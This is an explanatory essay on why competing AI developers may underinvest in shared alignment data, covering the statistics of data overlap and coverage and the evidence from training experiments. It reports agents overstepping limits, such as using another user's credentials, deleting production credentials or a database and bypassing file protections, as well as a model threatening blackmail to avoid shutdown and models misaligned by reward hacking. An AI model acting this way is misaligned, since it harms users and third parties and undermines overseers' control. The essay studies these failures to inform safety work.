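# Why competing AI developers may underinvest in shared alignment data

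## What is alignment-relevant overlap, and why might it be a public good?

Developers, the firms that train general-purpose language models, use data to shape how a model behaves, and the model behaves most dependably in situations that resemble that data. Alignment is the work of getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Alignment-relevant overlap exists when the situations in which a misaligned action would do harm also had a real chance of appearing in the training or test data. Creating this overlap costs money, but once the data exists, several developers can use it, and people who paid nothing benefit from safer models. Competing developers may therefore create too little overlap.

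Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the test report that accompanies the model, describes a session from internal trials. A user asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model had no login, and instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it identified as another user's, and used it.

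Suppose a developer's training data has no tasks in which an agent can't continue without a login and someone else's login is within reach. The developer could pay people to write a few hundred such tasks and label the correct behavior, which is to stop and ask. Little in those tasks would be specific to one developer's model, and other developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the model, told to keep a data job running, searched hidden credential stores and copied access tokens to another machine without permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Moonshot with a similar temptation. Each model used a colleague's credentials in one to six of 100 sessions. Those rates probably understate the tendency, because in some sessions the model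 never came across the credentials.

### How developers train a model, and what changes when it acts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer spends weeks or months training the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior using several kinds of data. Demonstrations give the model good answers to imitate. Preference data record which of two answers people liked better, and the developer rewards the model for producing answers like the preferred ones. For mathematics and code, where software can check the results, the developer rewards the model for answers that pass.

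Pre-training mostly takes computing power. Post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labor, although synthetic data has begun to reduce the labor. Most of the cost of covering a new situation is therefore paying people to imagine it, build it and decide what the model should do.

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agentic language model, or agent, pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. Developers make an agent by adding scaffolding to a model, which is software that lets the model plan, run commands and read the results. An agent's mistakes take effect before anybody has looked at them, and the limits on what the agent may do are mostly unwritten.

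*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with unwritten limits, using 500 scenarios built around harmless requests. In one, a user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the credentials. In paired scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with that passage and overstepped in 17.1% of cases without it. The scaffolding also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside a product that stops to ask for permission, and in up to 27.7% inside a permissive one.

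Good conduct in training therefore has to carry over both to new situations and to new scaffolding, a distinction that *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sets out. It does not always carry over. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a desktop with ordinary office programs, testers got it to produce a spreadsheet containing instructions for making mustard gas, and the company concluded that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in such settings. The trial was small, but the previous model gave similar results.

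### Overlap and coverage

The term "overlap" comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. A hospital that has never given a drug to patients over eighty cannot learn from its records how the drug works in that age group, no matter how many younger patients the records include. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the idea to the preference data used in post-training. Strictly, overlap would require every kind of user to have had some chance of judging every possible combination of prompt and answers. No dataset comes close to that, because there are too many possible texts.

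They avoid this problem by requiring less of the data. A model can handle a text it has never seen if the data contain the same combination of relevant features, such as topic, tone or correctness. (The next section gives the formal conditions.) Problems arise when features always occur together. For example, if every question about work received a formal answer, we cannot tell from the data whether people liked the formality or merely tolerated it.

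The same reasoning applies to the borrowed token. Suppose every working login that the agent finds in its training data belongs to the user. Then whenever a login works, the agent is also allowed to use it, so the model can't learn from the data which of the two conditions should govern its conduct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write about people's ratings of text, not about actions on a computer, so the extension to agents is an inference.

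Coverage is the degree to which a body of data meets the overlap condition. More data doesn't always increase coverage, and a million more coding sessions in which every login belongs to the user would not narrow the gap at all. Overlap is "alignment-relevant" when it covers situations where a wrong guess could do serious harm. An agent that meets an unfamiliar route into a payroll system is in such a situation, but one that meets an unfamiliar way of naming files is not. Many of these high-stakes situations are rare, which makes them easy to miss in tests too. Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 on around 100,000 model queries built from about 750 starting scenarios, and acknowledged that a sample this much smaller than a full deployment is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

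No published work appears to use the phrase "alignment-relevant overlap". The idea joins two literatures that rarely cite each other, one on what data must contain for a model to generalize and one on who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to connecting them. In its model, firms invest in safety by collecting data, and accidents become rarer as the number of data points grows. But only the number matters in the model, so a data point that fills a gap in the data counts the same as any other. The model also covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

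### Who benefits and who pays

Economists sort goods by two properties, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others. An hour on a particular chip is rivalrous, but a set of credential scenarios is not, because ten developers can train on it without using it up. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. The logs in which Anthropic and OpenAI found their agents' misconduct are excludable, and Lim and Neo point out that independent researchers cannot use them.

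A public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A club good is also non-rivalrous, but its owners can exclude outsiders, as with a satellite network. A file of credential scenarios can be a club good while it sits on a private server and become a public good once its owner posts it openly. "Shared coverage" here means alignment-relevant data, environments, tests or incident records that more than one developer can use, whether access is open to all or limited to members.

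A spillover is a benefit that one developer's investment brings to other developers. Anthropic built an automated system for auditing its own models and released a version of it, called Petri, as open-source software. Lim and Neo, at a research company in Singapore, adapted Petri to examine models from three other developers. Those developers can now read about their models' weak points for free.

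External harm is damage that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored beside it. The company had chosen to use an agent, but anyone else who depended on the records in that database had not, and would have had no say in how much the developer spent on preventing the loss.

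Free riding means contributing less to a shared good because others already provide it. Qu and colleagues have promised to release their 500 scenarios publicly, and a developer that expects such releases has a reason to write fewer of its own. Blomquist and colleagues argue that when many actors reason this way, total investment in safety falls below the level that is best for everyone.

Spillovers and external harm can each cause a shortfall without the other. A developer with no competitors could not free ride on rivals or accidentally help them, but it would still have too little reason to prevent harm to third parties. Even if a law made developers pay for all the damage their models cause, it would not compensate them for scenarios that improved a rival's product.

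### A chain of four links

The case for expecting a shortfall rests on four claims:

1. Better coverage improves alignment.
2. Part of the benefit reaches other developers and the public.
3. The developer that pays is not compensated for that part.
4. Competition does not make up the difference.

If any one of them fails, the argument weakens or changes shape, and the evidence for them is uneven.

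Coverage plausibly improves alignment, but missing data are not the only possible explanation for what agents do wrong. OpenAI suspects that its model's overreach comes partly from greater persistence. A written rule can also replace some of the training examples a developer might otherwise pay for, at least where somebody has foreseen the problem. In another of their tests, Lim and Neo gave each model a write-protected file that stood in the way of its task, and the models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the researchers added a project rule against doing so, the models from DeepSeek and OpenAI stopped entirely, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

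The claim that the benefits extend to other developers has firmer support, at least for tests. Qu and colleagues could connect their scenarios to a new agent product with about 100 lines of code. Training data may be harder for others to reuse if it has to fit one developer's scaffolding.

Tsoy finds that a model provider may underinvest because it is "not fully compensated for the surplus" its safety work creates. The businesses that buy access to the model bargain over the fee and keep part of that surplus. The main version of the analysis has a single provider, so there is no rival developer to benefit from a spillover. The analysis therefore supports the claim through a different mechanism from the one the credential example suggests.

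Competition is the least settled of the four. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and earlier race models show how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. But Tsoy finds that competing businesses downstream of the provider generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe conditions under which two profit-seeking firms that are equally advanced and not too far beyond what is safe both pause without a government telling them to. Safety improves at a fixed rate in their model regardless of what the firms do, so the result concerns how fast firms advance and leaves open whether they would pay for coverage.

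### Too little made, or too little shared

Discussions of underinvestment often treat two failures as one. Underproduction means nobody builds the data, even though its total value to everyone would exceed its cost. Undersharing means somebody has built the data, but others who could use it at almost no extra cost cannot get it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that markets probably undersupply exploratory safety research. It bases this on the research's high upfront costs, the ease with which others can use the results, and the large spillovers that economists regularly find from work of this type. The inference is reasonable, but the paper draws it from general features of research and does not measure a gap in safety data.

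Undersharing is easier to observe. Anthropic and OpenAI each found credential misuse by monitoring their own internal traffic, and outsiders learned of it through summaries of a few incidents. Lim and Neo had to use a public collection of coding sessions instead. Their results give a rough idea of how much access to real material helps. An automated judge compared test sessions with genuine ones. It mistook the tests for genuine sessions 29% of the time when a model had invented the whole scenario, and 42% of the time when the test continued a real session. Genuine sessions scored 43% in the same comparison. Public data therefore closed nearly all of the gap between invented and genuine sessions, but only for ordinary coding work that people were willing to publish.

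Developers sometimes have good reason not to share data. Real logs contain customers' code and private messages. Anthropic uses internal transcripts and code in its own audits, and the public version of its tool comes with a smaller set of scenarios. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes models more capable, so publishing it may spread those capabilities as well as precautions.

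A policy that fixes one of the two failures can worsen the other. If two developers each write the same 1,000 credential scenarios in secret, the industry has paid for 2,000 scenarios but has only 1,000 distinct ones. Requiring both developers to publish would end the duplication, but it would also give each a reason to wait for the other to write the scenarios.

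## Why does alignment training fail where data are thin?

The argument depends first on the claim that better coverage improves alignment. Long before language models existed, statisticians worked out what a dataset must contain for anyone to predict an action's outcome from it. Researchers have since applied their conditions to preference data, generated text and agent logs.

### The overlap condition

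In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. A language model is a policy: the context is everything in its input, and the action is the text or command it produces. The data policy is whatever produced the records. The deployed policy is the one whose behavior we want to predict or improve. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, state overlap as a relation between the two. With μ for the data policy, π for the deployed policy, a for an action and x for a context, they require that

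μ(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

If the deployed policy might take an action in some context, the data policy needs to have had some chance of taking it there. It does no harm if the data also contain actions that the deployed policy never takes. This condition takes the mix of contexts as given. Agents can reach new contexts, so their data need to cover contexts as well as actions.

Suppose that in every recorded case where a login failed, the policy that generated the data stopped and asked. We want to know how well a new policy would do if it asked 90% of the time and tried somebody else's credential the other 10%. Its average result would be 0.9 times the average result of asking plus 0.1 times the average result of trying the credential. We can estimate the result of asking from the records, but not the result of trying the credential. The records would be identical whether trying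 it was harmless or disastrous, so no method of analyzing them can determine which is true.

Training can also fail on answers the data don't cover. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on a fixed file of preferred and rejected answers. There are three possible answers, but the starting model only ever gives the first two, so the file contains comparisons of only those. Training fits the file almost perfectly, but it makes each of the two answers slightly less likely than it should, say by 5%. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing 5% goes to the third answer, and nothing in the file counts against this because nobody has judged that answer. The usual objective penalizes departures from the starting model, and because that model never gives the third answer,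 the penalty can be infinite despite the nearly perfect fit.

Exact zeros are rare in practice because the final layer of a language model gives every possible response some positive probability, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*. But a response with a probability of one in a billion technically satisfies the condition and will still be missing from any real dataset. Schweisthal and colleagues add that the randomness in a text generator is often local, varying the wording but not the strategy, so a thousand samples may all take the same approach.

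### Preference labels as potential outcomes

In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and doctors observe only one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this idea to preference data. The "treatment" is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the outcome is a label recording which answer the person preferred. Each person has a potential label for every pair of answers they could have been shown, but the dataset contains only one or a few of these labels. Post-training often relies on a reward model, which scores the language model's answers by predicting people's judgments, including the labels that nobody recorded.

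Three assumptions together are enough to make this possible:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the person's actual preference for the pair they saw.
- **Unconfoundedness:** no hidden trait affects both which texts a person sees and which they prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two answers has a probability above zero and below one.

Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do. If the developer knows who the experts are, it can study them separately, but then positivity has to hold within each group, meaning that experts and laypeople must each have had some chance of judging both plain and technical answers.

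Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. The paper replaces it with two weaker assumptions about features of texts, which it calls latent because nobody labels them. Latent sufficiency means that some set of features fully determines the reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features has a positive probability of appearing. This is easier to satisfy because there are far fewer combinations than texts. Ten yes-or-no features, for example, have only 1,024. If both assumptions hold, a model can predict the label for an unseen text from the average label of recorded texts with the same features.

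One experiment tested what happens when features nearly always occur together. It used answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated labels from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. The training sets each had 15,000 pairs and differed only in how strongly the two scores were correlated. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs drawn from the same mix as the training set fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

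Only pairs on which the two features disagree can show which one matters more. If the scores follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half the data when the features are uncorrelated and about 14% when their correlation is 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the experiment isn't far from ordinary conditions. A developer that tested its reward model only on data resembling the training set would have seen a loss of less than two points and might have dismissed it.

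Their second experiment removes overlap altogether. It uses a well-known preference dataset in which people judged answers to ordinary requests only by how helpful they were, and answers to provocative prompts only by how harmless they were. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, helpfulness on provocative prompts and harmlessness on ordinary requests. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to build training sets of 30,000 examples with any mixture they wanted.

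The table compares three reward models by their accuracy, in percent, on test examples whose objective did not match the prompt type. The basic model took the objective (helpful or harmless) as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each objective. The third added adversarial training, which discourages the model from relying on the type of prompt.

| Share of training examples with matching objective and prompt type | Basic | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversarial training |
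|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched examples and 64% to 68% on matching ones. The most sophisticated design did slightly worse than the simplest. When 10% of the training data (3,000 examples) were mismatched, the most sophisticated design gained more than five points, about half of what it would gain from an even mixture. The simplest gained one point. Better methods could not replace the missing data here, but they improved results much more once a small amount was available.

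The improvement came with a small drop in the adversarial model's accuracy on matching examples, from 68.4% to 66.3%, because the training sets stayed the same size and mismatched examples displaced matching ones. The experiment was also limited in that many of the labels were synthetic and the reward models were small networks that used the fixed internal features of an eight-billion-parameter language model. Fully training a larger model might give better results.

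### Measuring coverage

Overlap either holds or fails, but developers need to know how thin is too thin. The coverage coefficient measures this. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as the expected ratio of the deployed policy's probability to the data policy's probability, averaged over the actions that the deployed policy takes:

C = E[π(a | x) / μ(a | x)], with a drawn from π.

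Suppose the data policy asked for permission 99% of the time and went ahead without it 1% of the time, while the deployed policy does each half the time. The ratio of the deployed policy's probability to the data policy's is about 0.5 for asking and 50 for going ahead, and averaging these over the deployed policy's actions gives a coefficient of roughly 25. The coefficient would be 1 if the two policies were identical and infinite if the data policy never went ahead without permission.

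The larger the coefficient, the more data a guarantee requires. In one result that Huang, Li and colleagues use, the upper limit on the trained model's shortfall grows in proportion to the coefficient and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. A coefficient ten times as large therefore requires a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

The same ratios serve as weights when somebody reuses old records to evaluate a new policy. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The trouble is that a few runs can end up with most of the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures this with the effective sample size:

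effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For example, 1,000 logged runs from the data policy above might include 990 in which the agent asked, each with a weight of 0.5, and 10 in which it went ahead, each with a weight of 50. The weights add up to 495 + 500 = 995, and the squared weights to 247.5 + 25,000 = 25,247.5. The effective sample size is therefore 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. Dividing 1,000 by the coverage coefficient gives almost the same answer, because the coefficient equals the average squared weight. If one of the 10 heavily weighted runs ended in harm, it would add five percentage points to the estimated harm rate, compared with 0.05 points for one of the other 990.

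A large effective sample size doesn't prove that overlap holds. Suppose the deployed policy does something 5% of the time that the data policy never did, and otherwise behaves the same way. Every logged run then has a weight of 0.95, and the formula gives the maximum of 1,000. The only warning is that the weights average 0.95 when they should average 1. Analysts who don't know the exact probabilities, or who rescale the weights to average 1, will miss it.

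Long tasks make this worse because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain this "curse of horizon" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If the data policy chose an action 50% of the time and the deployed policy chooses it 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.2. A 50-step run in which the agent chose that action every time has a weight of 1.2^50, or about 9,100.

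That run is an extreme case, since most runs mix the two actions. The coverage coefficient for whole runs is about 7, so 1,000 logged runs are worth about 140. But the coefficient rises very quickly with the size of the change in policy. If the deployed policy chose the action 90% of the time instead of 60%, the coefficient would be about 55 billion, and no log of realistic size would be useful.

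This problem arises even when the two policies are nearly the same. To save time in reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on answers generated by a slightly older version of it. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes how small differences between the versions on each token, a short chunk of text, multiply over a long answer until a few answers dominate each update and the reward can collapse. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper limit on the effective sample size that falls exponentially as the two policies diverge.

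When the current state captures everything that matters for what comes next, the data only have to cover each pairing of state and action, not every complete sequence. Jiang and Xie imagine a system that always returns to the same state and offers the same two actions. Weighting whole runs still fails exponentially there as runs get longer, even though a modest dataset contains all we need, which is the average result of each action. But an agent's state includes its files, its permissions and everything it has read and written so far, so two runs seldom pass through the same state. Covering state-action pairs therefore helps with agents only if somebody finds a much more compact description of the agent's state.

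### What collecting new data changes

Instead of relying only on a fixed file of data, developers can collect data "online" by having the model produce new answers as it trains. Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with online samples can manage with partial coverage in the original file, while DPO and a similar offline method need global coverage. Global coverage means that the ratio of probabilities stays below some limit for every policy the model could turn into, so every possible answer needs a reasonable chance of appearing. Partial coverage requires this only for policies close to the starting model.

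The difference arises because DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point only on answers in the dataset. In online training, the developer draws fresh answers from the current model, so an answer outside the dataset incurs the penalty as soon as the model starts giving it. Song and colleagues added a penalty on fresh answers to DPO and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize posts. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and it stayed closer to the starting model. Because the fresh answers had no labels, they added no information about which answers people prefer.

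A developer can also train a more cautious model without adding to the dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues study overoptimization, in which a model's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality falls, because the model has drifted to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. They replace the usual penalty with one that grows much faster when the model favors answers that are rare in the data. The dataset then has to cover only the good policy that the developer hopes to match, not every policy the model might learn. For the agent that can't log in, the dataset would still have to include examples of stopping to ask. Otherwise, the method guarantees only behavior about as good as the best behavior in the dataset.

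New labels help more than new samples alone. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze training in rounds, where the current model writes answers and people or another model compare them. Each round moves the model closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and the labels on them are more informative. To reach an error of ε, this training needs a total amount of data that grows like C × ln(1/ε), while any method limited to the starting model's answers needs roughly C / ε². At an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, C is multiplied by about 5 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

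However, C appears in both formulas. Even the first round has to be large enough to make up for poor coverage in the starting model, and C can be enormous if that model almost never produces the right action. The theorem also assumes that labels exactly follow a simple model of preferences. According to the paper, repeated training on the judgments of a single AI annotator can make a model worse.

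Online training has a more basic limitation for agents. Song and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both draw their prompts from a fixed distribution, so their online methods widen the range of answers but not the range of situations. An agent that practices in an environment with no stray credentials will never come across any, however long it trains. Someone still has to bear the cost of building an environment that contains them.

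### What can still be said without overlap

Data that can't determine an answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to companies that want to change an agent they already run. For example, a company might plan to add a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else. It can replay its old logs to check where the gate would have stepped in. The logs give the outcome wherever the gate would have done nothing, but nobody knows what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the old system never refused anything.

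For those runs, the company can assume the best outcome and then the worst. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 logged runs would have gone ahead unchanged and 9 of those ended in harm. If none of the other 100 would have caused harm, the harm rate is 0.9%. If all of them would have, it is 10.9%. A log ten times as long would reduce the random error in both figures, but the ten-point gap would remain. Longer tasks tend to widen the gap, because each step is another chance for the new system to depart from the log.

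Zhao and colleagues tried this in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then reran only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the environment. They reached the same decisions as with live tests, using about half as many calls to the agent. When the log omitted the step at which harm occurred, the highest harm rate they couldn't rule out rose by up to 2.5 times for a gate that ends the run instead of allowing another try.

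Bounds of this kind need an outcome with a known worst value. Whether the run caused harm is such an outcome, because the answer is yes or no. The amount of harm may have no known worst value, in which case the upper bound is useless. The approach also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the gate in advance, because an agent that knew might behave differently before reaching it.

Large usage logs are a poor substitute for data collected on purpose. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider logs in which users choose their own model, so the people who pick a model may be the ones who like its style. They show that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with reruns of each model on stored prompts, is enough to determine how good the models are if the experiment covers the kinds of output the reruns produce. The log makes the estimates more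 precise but cannot replace the experiment. Their proof applies to single answers, not to conversations or other repeated interactions. If the same holds for agents, the developer with the most users does not automatically have the best coverage.

### Don't large models generalize far beyond their data?

Although alignment training can fail where data are thin, language models deal sensibly with requests unlike anything in their training data. Latent features explain much of that success. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, two features determine how good an answer is. The first answer has only the first feature and earns a reward of 10. The second has half of each and earns 5.5. A model trained on these two answers can work out that an answer with only the second feature would earn 1, although the data contain no such answer.

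They also simulated this with 100 possible answers described by 16 features. The training data compared only the first 50 answers, but those varied enough to separate the effects of all 16 features. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among the 50. In a second simulation, the answers had no features in common, so learning about one revealed nothing about the others. DPO raised the average probability of answers outside the data, regardless of whether they were good.

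Pre-training gives large models a huge stock of features. A model trained on much of the internet has surely seen the difference between using your own password and using someone else's. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study what a model carries over from such text. They measure coverage by how often the model gives a good response so little probability that a given number of tries would probably miss it. They prove that a model tends to inherit the coverage of its training text, and that it is unlikely to have good coverage on a task the text doesn't cover. In one experiment, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage got worse, so a better average fit doesn't guarantee better coverage.

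A model can also have a feature without having learned that the feature should determine its decision. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models used features from a pre-trained language model, but still scored below 55% when the objective and the type of prompt never varied independently in the training data. An agent could likewise know whose login it has found without having learned that the owner's identity should determine what it does.

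Grouping actions into broader types can hide gaps in the data without filling them. Schweisthal and colleagues sort texts into a few strategies so that each appears often enough to learn from. This may be enough for choosing the tone of a headline. But if one group were "log in with an available credential", the data could cover it thoroughly and still contain no case in which the agent lacked permission. Overlap has to hold for the distinctions that determine whether an action does harm, so someone has to identify those distinctions.

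The objection is partly right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient for learning the right answer but not necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several environments. Even when the alignment data don't determine the right action, the model may still choose it. Pre-training or a written rule may lead it there, as a project rule did for two of the three models in Lim and Neo's tests with the write-protected file. But a developer can't tell from the alignment data whether that has happened. It has to test the model in that situation, which requires much the same scenario as training would have.

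## Does adding coverage change how agents behave?

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in tests where the new models handled email at a fictional company and discovered that an engineer was about to shut them down, they sometimes threatened to expose the engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this behavior, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, largely to the shortage of safety data in which models had tools.

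They also considered whether the safety training or the tasks meant to build the model's skills had accidentally rewarded the behavior. In a later experiment, a smaller model's alignment improved during reinforcement learning even without any special data, which they took as evidence against both causes. The experiment used only safety environments, so it is weaker evidence about the skill-building tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that where the safety data gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in stories.

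*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a similar result from 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, corrected the models only in settings that resembled a chat.

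*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* gives reasons to expect such gaps. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In the paper's example, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. A working agent would get the same news from a company email about a software update, mixed in with unrelated details such as lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would not be told that it faced a choice, and it could respond with any command its tools allow. A good answer to the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave. The authors call their case preliminary, but they argue that training a model on short descriptions has the same weakness as testing it on them.

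### Near-copies of the test, and reasons for refusing

Anthropic first tried to cover the missing situations directly. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios structured like the tests, in which an agent has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the agent passed up the opportunity. The average rate of misaligned behavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

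They then generated the answers again with an extra instruction that led the model to discuss its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The scenarios were of the same kind and the agent still refused, but this time the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1%. A much smaller dataset did equally well. It had 3 million tokens of chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

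This complicates the case for coverage, because the near-copies should have worked best if coverage simply meant resemblance to the test. The latent features discussed in the previous section may explain the result, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test this. A bare refusal doesn't show which feature of the situation mattered. The agent may have turned down the blackmail because it was wrong, or may have ignored it while doing other work. An explanation identifies the feature that should decide the matter, so a few explained examples may make that feature clearer than many unexplained ones.

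The near-copies also failed to reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit, although they improved the model's scores on the tests they resembled. The model trained on advice did best in that audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way. If a developer trains a model on near-copies of a test, the test can stop revealing misalignment that the model still has.

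Kutasov and colleagues made one successful change with hardly any new material. They took existing safety exercises built around a harmful request, kept the user's message, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. This may be because safety problems never appeared alongside tools in the original exercises, so the data could not show whether the same standards applied when tools were present.

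OpenAI has also found that alignment training can carry over to new areas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial behavior. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

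### Adding good conduct to pre-training

If a model falls back on pre-training where safety data are thin, developers could change its default behavior by adding to its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about AI systems behaving well. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted comments on ordinary documents, writing them in the voice of the assistant they wanted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an already pre-trained model further on documents that promote compassion for animals.

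| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Brazilek and Tidmarsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 6.9 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total | 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the total | About 3,000 documents |
| Main result | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | Risky choices in moral dilemmas were about 18 points less common | 77% on a test of compassion for animals, against 40% with question-and-answer pairs |
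| After later training | 13%, against 35% for the ordinary model | Lead persisted | Lead disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples |
| General abilities | 2 to 4 points lower on average | Largely unchanged | No loss found |

Tice and colleagues began with 2,671 questions, each offering an AI one aligned and one misaligned option. For every question they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned option and the text explains why it avoided the other. They also tested the model on 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook, for which they had generated no documents. Misaligned choices fell on these questions too, from 40% to 6%.

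Removing discussion of AI from the training text worked less well, lowering the rate on the first set of questions only to 31%, even though the filter flagged about 9% of the text. This makes sense if coverage matters, because the filter removes examples of AIs handling difficult situations well along with examples of AIs misbehaving.

However, these tests were close to the added data. The textbook questions had the same format and dealt with similar risks. Fiction about friendly AIs worked much less well when Tice and colleagues tried it, and they acknowledge that the main documents' similarity to the test may explain most of the difference. The questions are also easy for stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. Above all, the experimental models were too weak to work as agents, so the study measured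 only their answers to written questions.

The added documents did not protect the model against later harmful training. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

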